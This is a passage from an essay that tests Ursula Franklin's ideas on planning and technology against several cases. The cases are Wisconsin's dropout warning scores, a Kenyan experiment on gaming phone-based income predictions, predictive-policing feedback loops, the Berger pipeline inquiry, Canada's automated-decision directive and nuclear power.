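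The researchers tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils just above and just below the cutoff between moderate and high risk, which was an estimated chance of about 75.5 per cent. These pupils are nearly alike apart from the label and whatever help it brought, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would measure the label's effect. The estimated jump was about 5 percentage points, but the data fit anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of nearly 12.

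A gain of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a school in the bottom half of the state's rankings and one near the top. The study therefore does not show that the warnings failed. Only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the line to be included, and the method cannot measure the effect on those far below it, who presumably needed the most help. But an earlier trial that the researchers describe was also discouraging. In 2014 the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to use an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence and no measurable improvement in anything else.

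One likely explanation is that identifying high-risk pupils does not by itself help them learn. The designers forecast pupils' risk with some care but left schools to work out how to respond. The state recommended that schools start with high-risk pupils, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave them no set guidance on acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. About two-thirds of districts regularly looked at the scores.

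The individual forecasts may also have been unnecessary. Five schools accounted for a tenth of all dropouts in Wisconsin, and within any one school a pupil's test scores or race added little to the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues calculated that choosing pupils by their school and district alone would have targeted help just as well. They warn that this may not hold in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

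Schools that relied on the scores could also have helped the wrong pupils. The scores underestimated nearly every pupil's chance of graduating, and white pupils' chances the most. Among pupils with an actual 80 per cent chance of graduating, white pupils had scores of around 35 per cent and others around 60. A school that helped pupils strictly in order of score, lowest first, would have helped white pupils before others who were equally at risk, although the programme was meant to do the opposite.

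Many pupils did not know about the system. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a "Predicted" Life* (2023), two Black students who had succeeded at school describe how surprised people were to hear about it. They say the "high risk" label discourages the pupils it was meant to help. Pupils can hardly avoid or resist a forecast they have not seen, so what Franklin called avoidance was not the problem here.

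The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores in October 2023, saying it wanted to explore tools that better met schools' needs. The department reported in *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal* (2026) that 92 per cent of students graduated on time in 2024–25, the highest rate since the current measure began in 2009–10. Those students went through middle school while the system was still running, so their graduation rate is not evidence against the warnings.

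A later theoretical paper, *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), addresses the counsellors' problem by comparing spending on better forecasts with spending on reaching more people. Reaching more people does more good unless the forecasts explain almost nothing about who needs help, or almost everything.

### Phone users in Kenya

Few pupils in Wisconsin could have changed their behaviour to suit the software, but borrowers in Kenya have good reason to change theirs, because many lenders there decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that one fraudster had studied a lender's decisions for months using 30 SIM cards, then taken $30,000 in a day.

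For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran a three-stage experiment with 1,557 people in Nairobi. Regulations did not allow them to make real loans, so they paid participants through an app that recorded calls, texts and other phone use.

1. In some weeks people used their phones as usual, and the app recorded what they did.
2. In other weeks the researchers paid each person for changing one habit, such as making more calls, and varied the habit and the payment at random.
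3. Finally they offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that the user was, for example, a high earner. Some people saw only the offer. Others also saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different numbers of calls and texts.

People who saw only the offer mostly guessed wrong about what the app rewarded. Their habits moved in the rewarded direction in 38.5 per cent of comparisons, which is worse than chance. When they could see the formula, their habits moved in the rewarded direction in 75.4 per cent of comparisons. Most of these changes were small and uncertain, and only 16.7 per cent were both in the rewarded direction and clearly more than chance.

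The researchers had built two kinds of formula. For the standard kind, they assumed that people would go on using their phones as before. For the other, they used the second stage of the experiment to estimate how easily people could change each habit, and gave less weight to habits that were easy to change. Texting was very easy to change. A given payment changed the number of texts people sent 49 times as much as the number of people they called during working hours. The table gives the typical difference between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them.

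| Formula | Hidden from users | Shown to users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Allows for changed habits | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula made its payments 23 per cent less accurate. Disclosing the formula that allowed for changed habits made payments only about 9 per cent less accurate, measured from the same starting point. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), gave the second figure as about 8 per cent.

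This is the clearest case of people making a system's predictions about them less accurate by responding to it. The planners measured that response beforehand and dealt with most of it. But the experiment has limits. Phone habits explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in people's incomes, so the formulas predicted income poorly even when nobody tried to manipulate them. And people earning a few dollars a week have less reason to cheat than someone who needs a loan or a fraudster with 30 SIM cards.

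Some responses were unintended. People whom the researchers paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, probably asking friends to ring them. The experiment changed the behaviour of these friends too, although they had not joined it.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also tried something close to Franklin's advice to ask people. In the appendix to their paper, they built formulas from people's answers to hypothetical questions about how they would change their phone use. For the formula that guessed income, they predicted an error of $3.88 with the standard version, $3.64 with the version that used the answers and $3.59 with the version that used the full experiment. Asking people thus gave most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost, but it gave no benefit for a formula that guessed intelligence. These results are calculations, and nobody has yet tried the survey formulas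 on real users.

### Patrols that follow their own records

Some American police forces have used software to decide where to send patrols. PredPol, the best-known product, uses mathematics from the study of earthquakes, treating each recorded crime as a shock that makes further crimes nearby more likely for a while. Officers go where it forecasts the most crime, and whatever they find there goes into the next forecast.

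In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated how PredPol, a predictive policing program, would direct drug enforcement in Oakland, California. They estimated from a national health survey that Black and white residents used drugs at similar rates, but the police had recorded most drug crime in a few neighbourhoods, largely poor and non-white. In the simulation, the software kept sending officers back to those neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

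Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explained this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with a simple model in which one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B.

1. An urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every one in B.
2. Each morning the officer draws a ball, goes to that neighbourhood and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

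If the officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on any day in A and 11 per cent in B, a fair division would send the officer to B on about 52 per cent of days. In the model, the share of days spent in B instead slowly rises towards 100 per cent, because B's pile of balls grows at a slightly higher rate and eventually contains nearly all of them. If the neighbourhoods have exactly the same crime rate, the division settles at a level that depends on the old records and luck. In that case, if the model starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

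This shift can take longer than any city would wait. If each neighbourhood starts with 100 recorded crimes, then by the time B has 100,000, A will still have about 53,000 and get roughly a third of the patrols. The shift is quicker when crime rates differ more and when the software discards old records, as PredPol does. When Ensign and colleagues ran their model with estimates from Oakland, the busiest neighbourhood's fair share was 57 per cent, but it was getting practically all the patrols within 1,000 days.

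The data also include crimes that residents report, wherever the officer is. If these reports are accurate and make up half of the data, the model's formula gives B about 54 per cent of the days instead of the fair 52, so most of the runaway effect disappears. The danger is therefore greatest for offences that people rarely report, such as drug use, and much smaller for burglary. However, Ensign and colleagues found that PredPol still seemed prone to the problem when they included reported crimes.

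As a remedy, they also propose that if the officer spends 90 per cent of days in one neighbourhood, the police should discard 90 per cent of the crimes the officer discovers there before updating the forecast. In the simulations, this restored roughly the right division of patrols. The method assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, at the true rate in every neighbourhood, which is generous to the police.

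Nobody in this model responds to the forecast in Franklin's sense. Residents of A and B commit crimes at a fixed rate, whatever the police do. The planner's own record of those crimes does change, but Franklin's definition of context as people and nature has no obvious place for that.

There is much less evidence of a runaway loop from the field than from simulations. George Mohler and colleagues, some of them founders of PredPol, reported in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015) that patrols in Los Angeles that followed the software reduced crime by about 7 per cent, while patrols that followed human analysts had no clear effect. Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu found a simpler problem, inaccuracy, in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023). They checked more than 23,000 forecasts that the software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018,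 and fewer than half a per cent matched a reported crime. Patrols are very unlikely to have prevented the predicted crimes, because the police said they had rarely used the forecasts.

### Who responded, and who could have known

The table sorts the cases by who or what responded, and by whether anyone could have foreseen it.

| Forecast | Does the thing predicted respond? | Who or what else responds? | Was this foreseeable? |
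|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane's path | No | Residents and officials | Largely, from earlier evacuations |
| Sepsis | Only to treatment | Doctors and nurses | Yes, by asking them |
| Risk to a child | Perhaps, after an investigation | Hotline staff | The overruling was, but not the particular fault |
| School dropout | Only if the school helps | Counsellors, to an uncertain extent | Yes, by asking schools what help they could offer |
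| Phone user's income | Yes, once users know the formula | Their friends | Its direction was, but its size took an experiment |
| Crime in a neighbourhood | Not in the simulations | Police records | Yes, by arithmetic |

Franklin's explanation fits the Kenyan experiment best and the hurricane evacuation nearly as well. It fits the least accurate forecasts badly, because Epic's first sepsis tool and the Plainfield crime forecasts were inaccurate before anyone could respond to them, and consulting plannees would not have made them more accurate. In Wisconsin the forecasts were good enough, and the problem was probably that too little was done in response.

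These cases support Franklin's advice better than her explanation. A counsellor could have told the state's designers that schools needed tutors more than lists, and nurses did tell the makers of TREWS what an alarm should look like. Allegheny County could not have guessed that its database would start returning zeros, but it had left its staff with the original files and the authority to disagree, which protected children from the fault.

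In all of these cases, someone kept both the forecasts and the results and let researchers see them, so the cases may not represent predictive systems in general. Organisations have less reason to share embarrassing results, and many never collect results at all. Testing is routine in medicine, yet only three of the 11 studies of sepsis alerts reviewed in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems* checked what happened to patients after a hospital switched the alerts on.

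## Planning to minimise disaster

Because some effects of any project will surprise even careful forecasters, Franklin also wanted planners to change their aim. In the fourth lecture she says that planners of technology normally try to maximise gain, and that the alternative is to minimise disaster. She takes this contrast from Berit Ås, a Norwegian sociologist and feminist.

Franklin learned the difference when her first child was born. She had prepared for it intellectually, but was still stunned by how random her days became. She still arranged things in advance, but in ways that left room for whatever happened. She says that women have developed such schemes over centuries, and that the schemes depend on experience and on judging each situation as it comes.

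Suppose a farming family has to choose between two crops, and good and bad years are equally likely.

| Crop | Good year | Bad year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 100 sacks | 20 sacks | 60 sacks |
| Millet | 60 sacks | 50 sacks | 55 sacks |

The family needs 45 sacks to get through the winter. A planner who wants to maximise gain will choose maize, but the family will choose millet, giving up an average of five sacks a year so that it never goes hungry.

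The table shows that maize yields more. To see that it is dangerous, a planner must also know how much the family eats and whether it has savings or a brother who would lend it grain. The brother may have had a bad year too, so minimising disaster requires close knowledge of the context, including how it changes when things go wrong.

This kind of caution is not limited to women. In *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976), James Scott described Southeast Asian peasant families close to hunger who preferred a reliable crop to a more productive one. People probably learn such caution by living near ruin. It can also keep them poor, because a family that always plants a reliable crop such as millet may never save enough to irrigate its land.

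The two strategies are easier to combine than Franklin suggests. The family can set a limit on the harm it will risk and then pursue gain within that limit. If it plants a sixth of its land with maize, it still gets 45 sacks in a bad year, and its average rises to nearly 56.

### The Berger Inquiry

In 1974 the Canadian government appointed a judge, Thomas Berger, to examine plans for a gas pipeline along the Mackenzie Valley in the Northwest Territories. One company, Arctic Gas, also wanted to bring gas from Alaska across the northern Yukon to join the Mackenzie Valley line. Berger (1977) wrote in *Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland* that the Arctic Gas project would need 6,000 construction workers in the north, about 130 gravel mines and 600 river and stream crossings.

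Berger heard 300 experts at formal hearings in Yellowknife, then took the inquiry to 35 communities and listened to almost a thousand residents. According to *The Immediate and Lasting Impact of the Inquiry into the Construction of a Pipeline in the Mackenzie Valley*, he provided interpreters, funded groups that wanted to take part, made the companies' information public and encouraged the press to come. NWT Timeline's *The Berger Inquiry* records that 81 of the 250 residents of the village of Old Crow spoke. Franklin particularly admired his appointment of an intervener to speak for the natural environment.

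The experts were most useful in explaining how the ground would respond to a pipeline. Both competing companies meant to bury their pipe and chill the gas, because warm gas would thaw the permafrost around it. But chilling the gas would create a new problem where the route crossed unfrozen ground. The cold pipe would freeze the soil there, the growing ice would push the soil upwards, and the pipe might break. The companies kept changing their remedy, and Berger thought each version was more complicated and less certain than the last.

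Businessmen in Yellowknife wanted the pipeline, while almost everyone in a distant native village opposed it. Berger concluded that the businessmen saw the land as a frontier and the villagers saw it as a homeland. "Mr. Berger, there will be no pipeline," a Dene chief, Frank T'Seleie, told him.

Berger also considered what would follow a pipeline, including more drilling, an oil pipeline and roads. He rejected as a "myth" the idea that officials can always protect the environment by attaching conditions to a project, however large. The Porcupine caribou herd, then at least 110,000 animals, calved on a limited stretch of the Yukon and Alaskan coast, and he expected a pipeline there to reduce the herd to a remnant within a lifetime.

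Berger therefore advised the government never to allow a pipeline across the northern Yukon, and to make the area a park where native people could still hunt. He assumed that industry would eventually need the gas from the Mackenzie Valley, and thought a pipeline there feasible without too much harm, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Berger Commission*. But he wanted a ten-year delay to settle indigenous land claims, and his second volume set out conditions for building afterwards. Franklin called the result a workable plan for going ahead with development while limiting the harm.

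The government accepted the delay. Nobody has built a gas pipeline along the valley or across the northern Yukon, part of which became a national park in 1984. But an oil company built a much narrower oil pipeline from Norman Wells, in the valley, to Alberta, and opened it in 1985, before the ten years were up. Ten years was also too short to settle all the claims. The Inuvialuit signed an agreement in 1984, but the Gwich'in and Sahtu signed theirs only in the 1990s.

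By then opinion had shifted. When Imperial Oil and its partners proposed a new gas pipeline around 2000, Indigenous groups negotiated the right to own a third of it. Stephen Kakfwi, who had worked for the Dene against the 1970s project, supported the new one as premier of the Northwest Territories. The federal cabinet approved the pipeline in 2011, but the companies abandoned it in 2017, after cheap shale gas had made it unprofitable.

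It is hard to say whether the delay prevented a disaster. The Porcupine herd had grown to about 218,000 animals by 2017. But the Central Arctic herd, which lives among Alaska's oilfields, also grew, from about 5,000 in the late 1970s to nearly 70,000 in 2010, before shrinking by two-thirds in six years. The Porcupine herd has less room to move its calving grounds, so Berger may still have been right about that herd. The delay's effect on residents is clearer. Nobody had to consult them in 1974, but they could later bargain as landowners and possible shareholders, which is about as much reciprocity as any plan in Franklin's lectures achieved.

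### A study that the government ignored

Franklin's other example is her own committee's study of the conserver society. From 1975 the committee held workshops, published background papers and a newsletter, and involved citizens' groups, regulators and industry from the start. It was concerned that decisions about energy and resources might have irreversible effects decades later. It concluded that Canada could plan to minimise disaster within its existing economy and political institutions, and called for policies to encourage conservation.

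The government did not take up the recommendations in 1977. Franklin says that the pursuit of gain in the 1980s made environmental and social disasters much more likely, but does not explain why ministers ignored the study. Berger had advised on a decision that the government had to make, with companies waiting and whole villages opposed, whereas ministers could ignore the conserver society study without immediate consequences.

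The Canadian government adopted some conservation measures, probably because oil had become expensive. In 1977 it began paying people to insulate their houses, and tens of thousands had urea-formaldehyde foam pumped into their walls. In December 1980 it banned the foam because of fears about the gas it gave off, and owners found their houses hard to sell. The evidence of harm turned out to be weak, and in 1991 a Quebec judge rejected the homeowners' claims after a very long trial. Saving energy was a sensible aim, but the foam was difficult to remove once it was in the walls.

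### Seven questions and small steps

In her last lecture, Franklin proposes a checklist for any public project or loan. She wants people to use it in public debate and add to it as needed.

1. Does it promote justice?
2. Does it restore reciprocity?
3. Are its benefits divisible or indivisible?
4. Does it favour people over machines?
5. Does it maximise gain or minimise disaster?
6. Does it favour conservation over waste?
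7. Does it favour the reversible over the irreversible?

When someone describes a project's benefits and costs, she adds, one should ask "Whose benefits and whose costs?" She also suggests giving planners some knowledge of context. When the chairman of Toronto's transit commission was her neighbour, a chauffeur drove him to work each morning, and she would have put a clause in his contract requiring him to take public transport.

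Franklin's advice to move in small steps comes from the question about reversibility. She says that most projects do not work out as planned, and that small steps let people learn as they go. *Ursula Franklin's tech project checklist*, a blog post, compares this to craft, in which the maker works closely with a material that may behave unpredictably.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why keeping a choice open has a value of its own. Suppose a dam is equally likely to gain a region $100 million or cost it $80 million. The average gain is $10 million, so a planner who has to decide today should build it. But suppose a year's study would reveal which result to expect, and the delay costs $10 million. If the planner waits, the region has an even chance of gaining $90 million or losing only the $10 million, for an average gain of $40 million.

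The advantage disappears if the study reveals nothing. Some projects also resist small steps, since half a pipeline carries no gas.

### Redemptive technologies

Franklin calls technologies that would repair the damage or meet needs that existing technologies leave unmet "redemptive technologies". Engineers could find some by reviewing what already exists. She hoped, for example, that Canada's nuclear engineers would one day dismantle reactors around the world. Researchers could find others by studying arrangements that work well, which attract much less attention than failures. People affected by technology could also develop their own, such as instruments for monitoring their health and surroundings.

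Cheap air-quality sensors and watches that track the heartbeat now do some of this monitoring. But the watches usually send their data to the manufacturer, so a device can meet the need Franklin described and also add to the control she worried about.

Franklin also wanted communities to keep three sets of books: one for money, one for gains and losses to people, and one for the health of nature and the built environment. The United Nations adopted an international standard for environmental accounts in 2012, but accounts of what a project does to people are still much rarer.

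### Scoring benefit claims

A hypothetical federal department pays a benefit to people who cannot work. Of the 100,000 claims it receives each year, 2,000 are false or mistaken. It buys software to score the claims and stops payment on the 5,000 with the highest scores until an investigator has checked them, which takes six weeks. The investigators find that 1,000 of these claims are false or mistaken. The other 4,000 claimants have done nothing wrong, and each has gone six weeks without the benefit.

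The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, partly by using software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over this in 2021.

Franklin's fifth question leads to a simple change in the imagined system, in which the department could pay people while it checks their claims. If the benefit is $300 a week, the department would pay $1.8 million to the 1,000 people with wrong claims before it caught them, and might recover some of that, but 4,000 people would be able to pay their rent. Officials would quickly understand the reason for the change if they knew when rent falls due and how little most claimants have saved. Franklin's rule for the transit chairman would require the managers to submit a claim themselves.

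Her question about people and machines suggests another possibility. Many of the suspicious claims may just be missing a form, and an officer with time to telephone could settle those in an afternoon.

### Canada's rules for automated decisions

Canada's federal government already has a checklist for such systems, called the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. New systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, and the government last amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies even to software that only helps an official decide, and it covers decisions about benefits and investigations. It would therefore cover the imagined system,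 but it doesn't bind the provinces, which run ordinary welfare.

A department has to complete an impact assessment when it starts designing a system and again before using it, then publish the results and keep them up to date. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on how the department will manage the risk, worth up to 77. The result puts the system at one of four impact levels.

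Systems at level two and above need a review by outside experts, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision at levels three and four, but not at levels one and two.

| Franklin's question | The claims software | What the department must assess |
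|---|---|---|
| Justice | Honest claimants pay for its mistakes | Effects on rights, equality and dignity, and bias in the data |
| Reciprocity | Claimants can appeal but cannot change the rules | Whom it consulted, and how people can appeal |
| Type of benefit | Taxpayers share the savings, and the supplier keeps its fee | Benefits to claimants and to the department |
| People or machines | Software replaces an officer's first judgement | Its reasons for automating |
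| Gain or disaster | Meant to save money | Possible harms and its measures against them |
| Conservation | Hardly relevant | Effects on ecosystems |
| Reversibility | Depends on whether the officers keep their jobs | Whether it can reverse a decision about a person |

The two approaches overlap a good deal, but they differ on reversibility. Under the directive, the department considers whether it can reverse the refusal of a claim, and Franklin would also ask whether it can withdraw the system. A claimant may win her appeal in a month, but a department that has dismissed its experienced officers may need years to replace them.

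The scoring gives consultation little weight. Suppose the claims system gets 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53 per cent, which puts it at level three. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 points for managing risk may take 15 per cent off its risk score, which would bring the system down to 45 per cent and level two. Only 10 of the 77 points are for consultation, so a department could get the whole reduction without speaking to any claimants.

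Officials who do not know the answer to a question are told to choose the option with the lowest score, so unknown risks are scored as if they were low. Franklin instead recommended great caution wherever effects are unknown.

A high score also never automatically rules a system out. Decisions at level four often have irreversible effects, but under the 2023 text a system at that level could still be used if the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, approved it.

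In other ways the directive is better than the checklist. It requires departments to test their data for bias, keep the right to inspect a supplier's software, explain refusals in plain language and monitor the results. Franklin gives no weights or thresholds, so her checklist cannot settle a disagreement about whether a project is just. Her questions are most useful before a department has decided to automate anything, and the official ones are most useful afterwards. The government also revises its own rules in small steps. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that officials have repeatedly changed the questions and scoring, and call the assessment a work in progress.

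### The risks of doing nothing

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, criticised the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should avoid anything that might cause serious harm. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that, taken literally, the principle forbids every choice, because doing nothing also carries risks. He thought it seemed to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers, often new and vivid ones, and overlook others.

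This objection applies to Franklin's fifth question if planners consider only the new project. If claimants waited twelve weeks for a decision before the department bought its software, and most now wait one, abolishing the software would hurt nearly all of them. Planners should ask the same question about the existing arrangement. Berger did some of this when he considered the route along the Alaska Highway, though he declined to endorse it before anyone had studied its social effects. Sunstein's own position is not far from Franklin's. He thought governments should sometimes guard against the worst case when it would be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability, provided they also consider the costs of doing so.

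Small steps run into Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what is wrong with it. He advised favouring technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to correct. A trial in one benefits office would soon show how many honest claimants fall behind with their rent. But just as the first thousand cars gave no hint of traffic jams, the trial would not show what happens when every adviser in the country has learned how to word a claim, and by then the old officers may have gone.

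A department can reduce this problem by keeping some officers in practice and by setting a date when the system will end unless someone makes a case for renewing it. Wisconsin was able to withdraw its dropout scores after eleven years, probably because its schools had never come to depend on them.

### Nuclear power

Franklin called atomic energy "an unforgiving and unforgivable technology" and refused to do research on it. Colleagues suggested that she at least work on waste disposal. She replied that she would be happy to once Canada had decided, as Sweden had, to phase out its reactors. Until then, she said, a good method of disposal would encourage the industry to produce more waste. Sweden has since abandoned its phase-out. Its parliament lifted the ban on new reactors in 2010, and its government now wants to build some.

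Ontario's move away from coal makes her position harder to defend. In 2003 the province got about a quarter of its electricity from coal, and in 2014 it closed its last coal-fired power station. Reactors that had stood idle since the 1990s replaced much of the coal power, and gas, wind and lower demand also helped. Consultants for the provincial government had estimated that pollution from the coal plants caused nearly 670 early deaths a year. But in a 2017 report for the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, Ross McKitrick and Elmira Aliakbari found that closing the plants had improved the air only slightly.

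The general comparison is much less doubtful. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in a 2007 *Lancet* paper that, in Europe, coal power caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, gas about 3, and nuclear power fewer than 0.1. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 100,000 Canadian homes use in a year.

Franklin could reply that these are averages, while a planner who wants to minimise disaster should consider the worst case. A reactor accident can empty a district for decades, as Chernobyl did. But United Nations agencies expected Chernobyl's radiation to kill 4,000 of the people most exposed to it, and if the estimate for Ontario is right, ten years of coal power there killed more. Nobody evacuates a city because of ordinary smoke, so deaths from coal are easy to overlook. Coal also fails the test of reversibility, since much of its carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

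Comparing death rates might not have persuaded Franklin. She wanted people to judge a technology by justice before efficiency, and death rates don't show who should live near the waste. Canada has since handled that question more as Berger might have. In November 2024 the organisation responsible for the waste chose an area in northwestern Ontario, after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed to continue with the process. Canada would have needed a site for its waste even if it had closed every reactor in 1989.
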